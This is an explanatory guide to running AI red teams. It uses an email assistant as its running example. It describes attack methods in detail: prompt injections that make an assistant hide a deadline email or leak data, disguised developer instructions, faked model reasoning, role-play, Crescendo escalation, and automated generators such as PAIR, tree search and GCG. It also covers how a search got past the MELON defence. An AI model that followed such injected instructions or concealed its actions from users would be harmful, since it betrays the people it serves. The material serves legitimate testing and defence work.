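# Staffing and running AI red teams that combine human testers with automated attacks

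## What it means to red team an AI system

Red teaming an AI system means attacking it, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails before an outsider does. The people and tools that do this work are the red team. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) loosely defines red teaming as the structured use of people or AI to explore a new system's potential risks. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes a fuller definition from a 2023 US executive order, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order counts discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour among the flaws, so the term covers much more than security in the narrow sense.

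Suppose a company is about to release an email assistant that can read a customer's messages, summarise them and send replies. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text how to respond to text in writing. In a red-team exercise, this assistant is the target.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a customer might ask an AI assistant to write a message impersonating a bank, and the assistant refuses. If the customer asks again, saying the message is for a staff training course, and the assistant writes it, the second request is a jailbreak.

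In a prompt injection attack, the instructions come from someone other than the user. For example, a stranger might send the customer an email containing instructions meant for the assistant. The assistant receives both the email and the customer's requests as text, and it may follow the stranger's instructions against the customer's wishes. As the security company Gray Swan puts it, the user in this case "isn't doing anything wrong".

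Terminology varies between companies. OpenAI calls a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions "direct" prompt injection, and calls instructions in material from a tool "indirect", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The distinction matters when reading a published failure rate, because in OpenAI's tests its GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones.

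*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that includes a scenario with an email assistant. The user asks the assistant to check for urgent mail. One message in the inbox looks like marketing but contains instructions for the assistant to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

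The judge is whoever or whatever decides whether an attempt like this succeeded. Most scenarios in the competition used two judges: a program that checked whether the assistant had taken the harmful action, and a language model that scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included concealment. If the assistant had marked the email as read but then told the user about it, the attack would have counted as a failure even though it did some harm. A judge can also be a list of keywords, a classifier or a human reviewer. Any judge stands in for the standard the owner cares about and can be wrong, so *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses separate notation for the judge and the standard.

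### The model and the application around it

The email assistant consists of a model, the developer's standing instructions, the connection to the mail server, the permissions on that connection, any filters on incoming text, and perhaps a button that the customer must press before a message goes out. A red team can attack the model alone or the whole application, and the results can differ greatly.

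Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had professional attackers test Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 simulated web environments, with ten tries in each. VentureBeat (2026) reports that 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the model without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The lower figure applies to Anthropic's own browser products. A company that builds an email assistant on the model through Anthropic's programming interface does not get those safeguards, so the 0.5% figure does not apply to it. The rates also change between releases. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 3.70% for Claude Opus 5 without safeguards, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software.

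Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the task the model is doing. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's published results that an injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Safeguards were off in both tests.

Attacks on whole applications often combine several steps, none of which would look alarming alone. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes one such operation by Microsoft's AI Red Team. The testers first used prompt injections in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions. A second injection made the system write a script that called those functions, and running it extracted private user data. A team with access only to the model could not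 have found this attack, because most of it took place outside the model.

### Microsoft's scheme for describing an attack

Because attacks vary so much, Microsoft's team records each one under the same five headings. The team illustrates them with the example of an email assistant that summarises messages.

| Element | Meaning | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under attack | The email assistant |
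| Actor | The person whose behaviour the red team imitates | A scammer |
| Techniques | The stages and methods of the attack, with the steps to reproduce it | An email with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show a malicious link |
| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | Language models often fail to separate their instructions from the data they process |
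| Impact | The harm that follows | The user clicks the link and loses data or installs malware |

Microsoft's full term for the techniques is "tactics, techniques and procedures", a phrase from computer security. The team matches them, where it can, to two public catalogues of attack methods maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with Impact, the last item in the table, and working backwards. For an assistant that can send mail, the worst outcome might be confidential messages leaving the company. The red team would then list the ways that could happen. A scammer's injection could cause it, but so could a customer who asks the assistant to send a contract to "Sam", if the assistant picks the wrong Sam. The scheme allows for an Actor with no bad intent, and the Microsoft team thinks harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across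 it by accident than when someone tries to extract it. The scheme leaves repairs out of the red team's job. At Microsoft, the product team develops the mitigation for each risk the red team identifies.

### Benchmarks and penetration tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method. It makes models easy to compare and takes little effort to rerun. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that it measures only kinds of harm that someone has already thought of. Red teaming takes much more human effort, but it can find new kinds of harm, or harms specific to the setting where the product will run.

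A second limit is that real attackers change their approach when it fails. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measures the effect of this on seven AI agents that browse the web. Fixed injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the injection and try up to 64 times, success rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%, though some of the rise must come from having more tries rather than from the revisions. The ranking of the models also changed. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate against fixed injections, at 0.49%, compared with 2.05% for Claude Sonnet 5, but the adaptive attack succeeded on 65.23% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 30.66% against Sonnet 5. A buyer who looked only at the fixed test would have chosen the model that was more vulnerable to adaptive attack.

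The two activities support each other. After their competition, Dziemian and colleagues turned 2,679 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and used it to test two models that had not taken part.

AI red teaming resembles a conventional penetration test, in which testers have permission to attack software and networks. They look for ways in, such as an unpatched server, a weak password or a badly configured database. These flaws are usually reproducible, and engineers can explain them and rate their severity without much argument. With a language model, by contrast, the same prompt may fail one day and work the next, nobody may know why it worked, and reasonable people may disagree about how harmful the reply was.

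In practice, AI red teaming overlaps with conventional security testing. In one operation, Microsoft's AI red team examined an application that processed video and found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common media tool. An attacker could use a specially made video file to make the server access internal resources. The flaw did not involve the language model, and any competent penetration tester might have found it. An email assistant that opens attachments could have the same sort of flaw, and a red team that tests only prompts would miss it.

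### Three ways to count success

Much red teaming needs no statistics. If a tester shows that one email can make the assistant forward a customer's invoices, the owner has learned something important, whether the attack works one time in three or one time in three hundred. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". The owner needs to know the attack's success rate when comparing two versions of the assistant or checking whether a fix helped.

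The usual success rate is successes divided by total attempts, as defined in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a survey of the field (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025). Other measures are the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds and the share of attackers who succeed at least once. If ten testers each attack the email assistant four times in each of five scenarios, such as leaking a password or hiding a deadline, they make 200 attempts. The table shows two ways that six successes might be distributed among those attempts.

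| Rate | Exercise A | Exercise B |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 6 of 200 (3%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Per scenario | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Per attacker | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

In exercise A, two of the ten testers know a technique that the others don't, and it works in most of the places they tried it. In exercise B, there is one weakness, and most testers find it. The per-attempt success rate is 3% in both, but the system's owner would respond quite differently to each.

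Gaps of this size occur in real exercises. Attackers in the competition succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate of the 13 models. They still broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%).

True per-attacker rates are harder to find in published work. The closest available figure is the rate for an attacker with a stated number of attempts, or attack budget. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a benchmark result of 0.2% for one attempt against Opus 5 and 2.0% for an attacker allowed fifteen.

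If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which *p* is 1% and *K* is 392, which makes the chance 98%. They chose 392 because of a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The higher-scoring method was allowed 392 responses per request and succeeded if the best one passed, while the other was allowed only one response, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

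Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula is a poor forecast. At 17.8% per attempt, the graphical-interface result for Opus 4.6 above, it predicts 98% success after twenty tries, but the observed rate after 200 tries was 78.6%. The attacks probably succeeded quickly on some test cases and kept failing on others, which is one more reason to ask for the per-scenario rate.

These rates don't measure the probability that a real customer will be harmed. Attackers in the competition could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, while a stranger sending an email would know neither. But a widely used assistant may process thousands of outside messages a day, so even a low success rate can produce victims. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge to extract secrets from an email assistant, in which about 6,000 attempts failed, and he still advises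 against deploying such a system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. His caution is reasonable because, even if the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would be compatible at the 95% confidence level with a true success rate as high as one in 2,000, and that estimate applies only to attackers like those who took part.

### From security red teams to mixed methods

Companies ran red teams against their own networks long before language models existed, and Microsoft's AI Red Team grew out of that work. Microsoft set it up in 2018 to look for traditional security flaws and for ways to fool earlier machine-learning models. In 2022 the methods began to diversify. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of attacks written by crowdworkers, and Perez and colleagues used one language model to write attacks on another. The same year, OpenAI brought in outside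 experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2, mostly by hand.

The work grew from early 2023, as Microsoft connected language models to search, databases and other tools, and each connection gave attackers something new to try. By October 2024 its red team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the number of products and the wider scope of testing made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that generates attacks, sends them and scores the replies. This is the team's account of its own workload, with no controlled comparison, but it is easy to believe, because a tester who must cover sound, images, several languages and a dozen connected tools will run out of time.

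Anyone organising an exercise has to choose between manual, automated and mixed methods. For the email assistant, a manual tester would write injection emails and check how the assistant responds. An automated attack generator would write and send thousands, revising them according to the results. A mixed exercise might start with one email that a person found to work, called the seed attack, and use software to produce variations. In OpenAI's experience, automated methods easily reach a larger scale but have tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that do not work.

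The other choice is between internal and external testers, and either group can write attacks by hand or rely entirely on software. When choosing between them, Ahmad and colleagues consider timing, expertise and the sensitivity of intellectual property. They see a use for internal testers early on, when their first observations can guide the external testers.

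## What human attackers find, and how to organise them

Attacking by hand mostly means trying something, reading the reply and changing the next attempt. For example, the red team might want to make the email assistant send a customer's confidential messages to a stranger.

### How a person attacks

The tester starts by guessing where the system might be weak. The assistant reads incoming mail and can send replies, so an incoming email might be able to trigger a reply that the customer never asked for. The guess should fit what the model can do. Large models can often read base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits, so a tester can try hiding instructions in it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same test would probably be wasted on a small model that can't decode the string. Microsoft's team also thinks its larger Phi-3 models may be easier to jailbreak, because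 in testing they were generally better at following users' instructions.

Next, the tester checks the guess with a harmless instruction, such as an email asking the assistant to end its summary with a particular word. This takes only a minute or two. If the word appears, the assistant is following instructions from incoming mail, and the tester can move on to instructions that could do harm.

Testers can also learn from refusals. If the assistant explains that it can't forward financial documents, the tester can ask for a different kind of document and see whether the answer changes. A short error message with identical wording every time probably comes from a separate filter, which the tester has to get past before the model receives anything. Models don't always explain their refusals accurately, so it helps to change one thing at a time.

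The tester then reframes the request, keeping the aim and changing the story around it. Role-play is an old example. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic staff got harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes several newer approaches from a public competition to attack AI agents, which are models that can take actions through tools. Some attackers formatted their text to look like the developer's standing instructions, often adding one exception to one rule. Others imitated the model's private reasoning, so that the model appeared to have already considered and approved the request. Others pretended that a new session had started, with different facts about the user. All of these worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one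 of the most resistant models in the competition, in a scenario where a shopping assistant knows that its user is 14 and must not buy a gun.

When rewording a request fails, testers may succeed by using a different type of input. Microsoft's testers attacked a model that accepts an image and a text prompt together. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when they typed the request, but often complied when they wrote the instructions across the image.

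Finally, a tester can chain several weaknesses together. In a conversation, the tester might start with an innocent question and ask for slightly more each time, so that the model's earlier replies make the next step look ordinary. Crescendo, a published technique that Bullwinkel and colleagues call highly effective, works this way. A chain can also run through different parts of an application, as in the Microsoft operation that began with the names of internal functions and ended with private user data. The testers wrote every injection by hand. With the email assistant, a tester might find out which folders its search tool can reach, plant an email that makes the assistant search them, and then look for a way to get the results out.

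### Simple attacks and gradient methods

Much academic research on attacking models uses gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the model's output. A program can use them to search for an input that makes a forbidden reply more likely, and the result is often a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader. The search takes a lot of computing power and typically needs full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide.

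Bullwinkel and colleagues found that "basic" techniques often worked as well as gradient methods in Microsoft's operations, and sometimes better. They also cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of phishing web pages that had evaded a machine-learning detector. In 100 pages that might have been designed to fool the detector, the attackers had relied on simple tricks such as cropping images or stretching logos.

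Microsoft's claim rests on experience rather than a controlled comparison, and a developer with full access to its own model may learn something from gradients. But the claim is plausible for whole applications, where the model is only one part that can fail. It's also a good reason to try simple attacks first, since real attackers probably will.

### What people notice

Human testers can look for harms that nobody has written a test for. Microsoft's team wondered whether newer models had become persuasive enough to run scams. The testers wrote a prompt that assured a model no user would be harmed, and added information about persuasion techniques. They then connected the model to text-to-speech and speech-to-text software, creating an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. This showed that someone could build such a system from readily available parts, but it didn't measure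 how many people would fall for it.

People also bring knowledge of a particular setting. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Koreans have a derogatory word for these universities, *jibangdae*, and their graduates can face discrimination in hiring and dating. An outsider could easily miss this prejudice in a model's reply, because a university place looks like a fair reward for effort. The participants used their own experience of discrimination to work out how to get biased replies from language models.

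All 20 participants belonged to the group under discussion, so the study can't show how many of these failures other testers would have missed. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated the same conversations as more harmful when the stereotype concerned their own group. The 20 participants also reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, as well as a greater sense of agency.

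Attackers often lack the knowledge to judge whether an output would actually hurt anyone. Some of the crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and the researchers didn't know whether those workers could tell a dangerous answer from nonsense. In another 916 attacks, workers tried to extract personal information. The model sometimes answered with an address, but some of the addresses were invented. A judge that only checked for addresses would have counted those replies as leaks.

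### The 2022 crowdworker study

Ganguli and colleagues' study is mainly of historical interest because the models are long out of date, but few exercises have described their testers so fully. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. It asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly, suggesting a few topics but leaving them plenty of freedom. At each turn, the worker chose the more harmful of two replies, and at the end of the conversation they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers considered about 35% of the 38,961 attacks successful.

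The workers didn't know which model they were attacking. There were three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four types:

- a plain language model, with one example conversation to make it act as an assistant;
- the same model with 14 example conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless;
- a model that wrote 16 replies, from which a separate scoring model picked the two least harmful;
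- a model that Anthropic had trained by reinforcement learning to earn high marks from the scoring model.

Based on the scoring model's scores, the reinforcement-learning models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the others. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type. The scoring model isn't neutral here, since Anthropic had trained the reinforcement-learning models to get high scores from it.

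The model that chose among 16 replies was the hardest to attack overall, though it often stayed harmless by being evasive. The 14 example conversations gave no clear protection. This surprised the researchers, because the same examples had made models less toxic in an earlier test with fixed prompts.

Even a crowd of 324 people left large gaps. The models had been trained on Python code as well as ordinary text, but the researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious programs. The collection also lacked the role-play attacks that Anthropic's staff found through their own informal testing.

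### The 2025 agent competition

Zou and colleagues ran their competition on Gray Swan's public platform from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated settings, without knowing which model they faced. The organisers added new settings and tools each week. Every setting had a specific goal, such as getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

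The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or roughly 3.4%, succeeded. The organisers' main published rate is higher, at 12.7%, because they divided successes by user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. By that measure, the success rate was 5.7% for direct attacks through the chat and 27.1% for indirect prompt injections. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, with rates of 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. Participants chose where to spend their effort, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference is large enough to matter to anyone testing an assistant that reads outside material.

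Every model failed repeatedly across all the target behaviours. Attacks that broke the more resistant models also tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. The success rates are a poor guide to current models, which are several generations newer.

### Choosing a format

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on human attackers. The human exercises lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. One of them, a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues, paid security professionals to attack computer systems in competition with an automated agent. The target wasn't an AI model, so the results wouldn't carry over directly, but the study gives an idea of what professional time costs.

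| Exercise | Format | People | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Open-ended, with suggested topics | 324 crowdworkers | Up to half an hour for five conversations | $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations on Mechanical Turk |
| Kim and colleagues | One assigned topic | 20 people affected by the stereotype | One session of 2 to 2½ hours | $38 |
| Lin and colleagues | Professional security test | Security professionals | 10 hours | $2,000 |
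| Zou and colleagues | Open competition with set goals | Almost 2,000 volunteers | About a month | Prizes from a pool of $171,800 |

Open-ended exploration suits a new product whose owner doesn't yet know what to worry about. When reviewers sorted a sample of the 2022 attacks into 20 categories, "Other" was a common choice, so a list of topics drawn up in advance would probably have missed some of those attacks. But testers who choose their own topics may all explore the same obvious ones. Assigning topics avoids this, provided somebody has thought of the right ones. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, which seems sensible. With the email assistant, testers could spend the first day exploring freely and the second on areas nobody had tested, such as calendar invitations or mail in Korean.

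There is less evidence about pairs. Feffer and colleagues list 14 exercises in which people worked alone and five in which they worked in teams. One of the team exercises, on healthcare, used groups of three to five. A pair makes most sense when neither person could do the job alone, for instance when a nurse can recognise dangerous advice and an experienced attacker can get the model to give it. For routine attempts, two people working separately will probably cover more attacks.

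An open competition brings in far more people than a company could hire, and they use a wider range of methods. But it needs a safe copy of the system, precise goals and a quick way to judge entries. It therefore works poorly for vague worries, such as whether an assistant could embarrass a customer, and for products the owner can't yet show to strangers.

### How prizes, scoring and instructions steer the search

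People look for whatever earns the reward. Mechanical Turk workers in the 2022 study received a fixed sum per set of conversations, so some of them reused a template. They asked for an insulting term for a group, changing only the group and the first letter of the insult each time. This produced more attacks but taught Anthropic little new.

Prizes for the total number of successes create a similar temptation. In the agent competition, Zou and colleagues found a template into which attackers could insert almost any harmful request. It worked on 58% of the behaviours they tested with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and on 33% with Llama 3.3 70B. The first submission of such a template is an important finding, but repeat submissions are much less important. The organisers also gave prizes for speed and for being the first to break a target. A first-break prize gives people a reason to work on targets that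 nobody has broken yet.

Scoring rules can exclude whole classes of attack. Feffer and colleagues mention exercises that gave no points for attacks that took more than a set number of turns. This rewards efficiency but gives participants no reason to try the gradual approach that Crescendo uses. Another exercise limited each message to 30 words, which would rule out most of the elaborate false instructions that worked on agents. If every success earns the same score, people also have little reason to pursue a serious failure when a trivial one is easier. Lin and colleagues told the professionals to prioritise severe weaknesses and record lesser ones along the way.

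The wording of the instructions may matter too. Feffer and colleagues rewrote instructions from five real exercises to name different harms, gave them to an automated attacker, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions explicitly defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. But there were only five original sets of instructions, so some other difference between them could explain both results.

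The researchers controlled which harm the instructions named, which makes this evidence stronger. Changing the harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. People may not respond to instructions exactly as a program did. Still, a report of no privacy failures means little if readers can't check whether anyone asked the testers to look for them.

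### The limits of human testing

The cost depends heavily on whom the organiser hires. The crowdworkers and Kim and colleagues' participants earned roughly $15 to $19 an hour, while Lin and colleagues' professionals earned $200 an hour. The competition paid less than $3 in prizes per successful attack, but that figure excludes the cost of the platform, the judging and the staff who analysed the 62,000 successes.

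Testers vary in skill and effort. In the 2022 study, about 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each. Some workers were also much better than others at drawing out harmful replies. The number of testers is therefore a poor measure of how much skilled attention a system received. An organiser would do better to count how many attempts each person made and how many different ideas those attempts included.

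Someone on their six-hundredth attack is likely to be tired and to reuse whatever worked before. There is less evidence on fatigue than on repetition, and the two are hard to separate, since a worker may reuse a template out of boredom or because it pays. Short sessions and a change of topic are easy precautions, and they also limit how long people spend with disturbing material.

Disagreement over harm is harder to fix. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32 on a five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating, so attackers evidently judged their own work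 somewhat differently from the reviewers.

The agent competition avoided some of this by defining success in advance for each setting. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts. Appeals are good at catching successes the judge missed, but participants have no reason to appeal a success it granted by mistake. Zou and colleagues later put the entries through a stricter judge before building a benchmark from them.

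More agreement among raters isn't always better. If people who have experienced a prejudice rate a reply as more harmful than everyone else does, they may be the ones who have understood the reply. A panel drawn entirely from Seoul's elite universities might agree almost perfectly about a remark on graduates of provincial universities (*jibangdae*) and still miss what was wrong with it.

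## How automated attack generators work

An automated attack generator goes through the same cycle of trial and revision as a human tester, but with software doing the work. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe a four-step cycle of this kind as the common structure of most adaptive attacks on language models. A simple version looks like this:

```
repeat until the attack budget runs out:
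    attack = generator.propose(goal)
    reply  = target.respond(attack)
    score  = judge.rate(goal, reply)
    if score >= threshold:
        save the attack for a person to check
    generator.update(attack, reply, score)
```

Suppose the goal is to make the email assistant archive an unread message without telling the customer. The judge scores each attempt from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counts as a success. Three rounds might go as follows, with invented scores:

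| Round | Proposal | What the assistant does | Score | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An email containing a bare command | Summarises the email and warns the customer about the command | 1 | Drop the bare command |
| 2 | The same request, presented as an office routine | Archives the message but mentions this in the summary | 5 | Keep the routine and work on concealment |
| 3 | A routine that includes a reason for leaving the message out | Archives the message and doesn't mention it | 9 | Save the attack and try a different approach |

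If the judge had returned only yes or no, rounds 1 and 2 would both have counted as failures, and only the text of the replies could have shown the generator that the second attempt came closer.

Access to the target also limits what a generator can learn from each round. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels: the attacker may see only the finished reply, may also see numerical scores such as the probability of each possible next word, or may have full "white-box" access to the model's internal numbers, which allows it to calculate gradients.

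Attack generators also succeed more often when they have information about how a defence works. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs an agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats this as a sign of injection. An automated search by Nasr and colleagues got past MELON 76% of the time without information about the defence, and 95% of the time with that information.

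### Templates and fixed lists

Some tools leave out the update. They send ready-made prompts from a list, or insert each harmful request into a set of templates, and record the scores. This requires only the target's replies and uses one query per prompt, so a team can repeat it after every change to the email assistant.

Templates that work on one model may be useless on another. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, tried ten popular templates from a public website. On average, the templates worked for 56% of harmful requests to Vicuna, an open model, but only 20% of those to GPT-3.5, 3% of those to GPT-4 and none of those to two Claude models.

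Lists of prompts also go out of date. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) ran four published collections of human-written prompts against eight models, and none succeeded more than 8% of the time on any model. They think the prompts were too simple, but developers may also have trained newer models on published collections.

The list must also suit the product. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) makes this point with the example of a banking chatbot. Such a chatbot may refuse a thousand questions about explosives and still reveal someone's account balance.

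### Rewriting by a language model

Chao and colleagues' method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), uses one language model to write and revise attacks on another. The attacking model's instructions state the goal and suggest one of three approaches: logical argument, an appeal to authority or role-play. The model writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and the judge's verdict, and assesses what to improve before trying again. The attacking model keeps this history, but the target receives each prompt as a new conversation. Neither model needs training, and the method works on any target that returns text.

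In the main experiments, PAIR ran 30 separate conversations of up to three attempts each, so it used at most 90 queries per goal. A successful attack on Vicuna took ten queries on average and cost less than three cents. Chao and colleagues report success rates of 88% for Vicuna and 48% for GPT-4, but 4% for Llama 2 and 0% for Claude 2. These models are obsolete, but the range suggests that a failed run is weak evidence of a target's safety, because the generator may have been too weak for that target.

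### Tree and evolutionary search

PAIR develops each line of attack separately. A tree search instead generates several variations of a promising attack, drops the weak ones and branches again from the rest. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes one such method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), as an extension of PAIR.

An evolutionary search keeps a population of attacks, changes the best ones and discards the worst. Nasr and colleagues used a language model to write the changes, and tested the search on two defences that add text to the prompt to keep the target model on the user's task. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded more than 95%.

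Tree and evolutionary searches can run on text replies alone, but a graded score helps because they have to rank failed attempts. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, they fed each filter's confidence score back into the search.

Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary method from 2024, sorts attacks into a grid, for example by type of harm and style of attack, and keeps the best attack in each cell. This stops one good attack from replacing all the others. But people have to choose the categories and, as *DiveR-CT* (2024) points out, supply starting examples.

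### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself. The model writes a batch of attacks, the judge scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring attacks more likely. Perez and colleagues used this approach in 2022, with a classifier for toxic replies as the judge, and later researchers have used their method as a baseline.

Like PAIR, reinforcement learning can work with text replies alone, but it needs many more of them. One experiment in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used 5,000 training goals with five attacks per goal, or 25,000 attacks in a single pass. A red team also needs an attacking model that it can retrain. Training an attacker makes most sense for a developer that tests many versions of the same product, since the trained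 model can keep producing attacks at little extra cost.

### Gradient search over tokens

Gradient search needs white-box access. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced a widely used version called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It adds 20 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, to the end of a harmful request. It then changes the tokens to make the target more likely to open its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun to agree will probably continue. Formally, GCG looks for the string of tokens *s* that minimises this quantity:

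loss(*s*) = −log *P*(agreeing opening | request followed by *s*)

Each step of the search has three parts:

1. For each of the 20 positions, use the gradient to list the 256 replacement tokens that seem most likely to reduce the loss.
2. Choose 512 single-token replacements at random from those lists.
3. Run the model on all 512 versions and keep the one with the lowest loss.

The original set-up repeats this 500 times, for a total of 256,000 queries.

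A red team without white-box access can build the string on an open model and try it on the real target. The GCG researchers built several strings on open models, and at least one of them worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Success on other companies' models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, probably because the strings had become too specific to the open models. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods unreliable for language models and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

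### Comparing the methods

Published success rates are a poor guide to which method is best. Zou and colleagues report a 56% success rate for GCG attacks on individual requests to a Llama 2 model, while Chao and colleagues report 2% for the same kind of attack on the same model. The two teams used different requests and judged success differently.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier research. Changing only the permitted length of the target's reply could alter the success rate by up to 30%. The study then tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences under standard conditions, using 510 harmful behaviours. No attack or defence was effective in every case. The models have since changed, but using more than one method is still sensible.

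| Method | What changes between rounds | Access needed | Example of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Nothing | Text replies | One query per prompt |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | The attacking model's conversation history | Text replies | Up to 90 queries per goal |
| Tree search (TAP) | The set of attacks still under development | Text replies | 25 trials per goal in Dheekonda and colleagues' test |
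| Reinforcement learning | The attacking model itself | Text replies | 25,000 attacks for one pass through 5,000 goals |
| Gradient search (GCG) | The tokens in the added string | White-box | 256,000 queries per goal |

### Why generators repeat themselves

Rewarding an attack generator only for success pushes it towards repeating its most successful attack. Suppose it has three attacks that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Using them equally often gives an average success rate of 80%, while using only the first gives 90%. Training therefore moves the generator away from the other two, even though they may reveal weaknesses that the system's owner would want to fix.

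Beutel and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-4 Turbo as the target and a smaller model as the attacker. When they trained the attacker without any reward for variety, as in Perez and colleagues' method, 96% of attacks succeeded. But the attacks scored only 0.02 for diversity, compared with 0.24 for an untrained attacker that succeeded 1% of the time.

Hong and colleagues had already tried a "curiosity" reward, which penalises attacks that resemble earlier ones. Beutel and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, took the idea further. They used a language model to prepare a large and varied set of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal and earned more for attempts that differed from the previous ones. The reward for each attempt was a product of four terms:

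*R* = *S* × *E* × *N* × *L*

- *S* is the judge's score for success.
- *E* measures how closely the attack resembles an example written for that goal. It applies only to the first attempt.
- *N* measures novelty, and applies from the second attempt onwards. It equals 1 minus the similarity to the most similar earlier attempt.
- *L* penalises long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise look original by adding irrelevant text.

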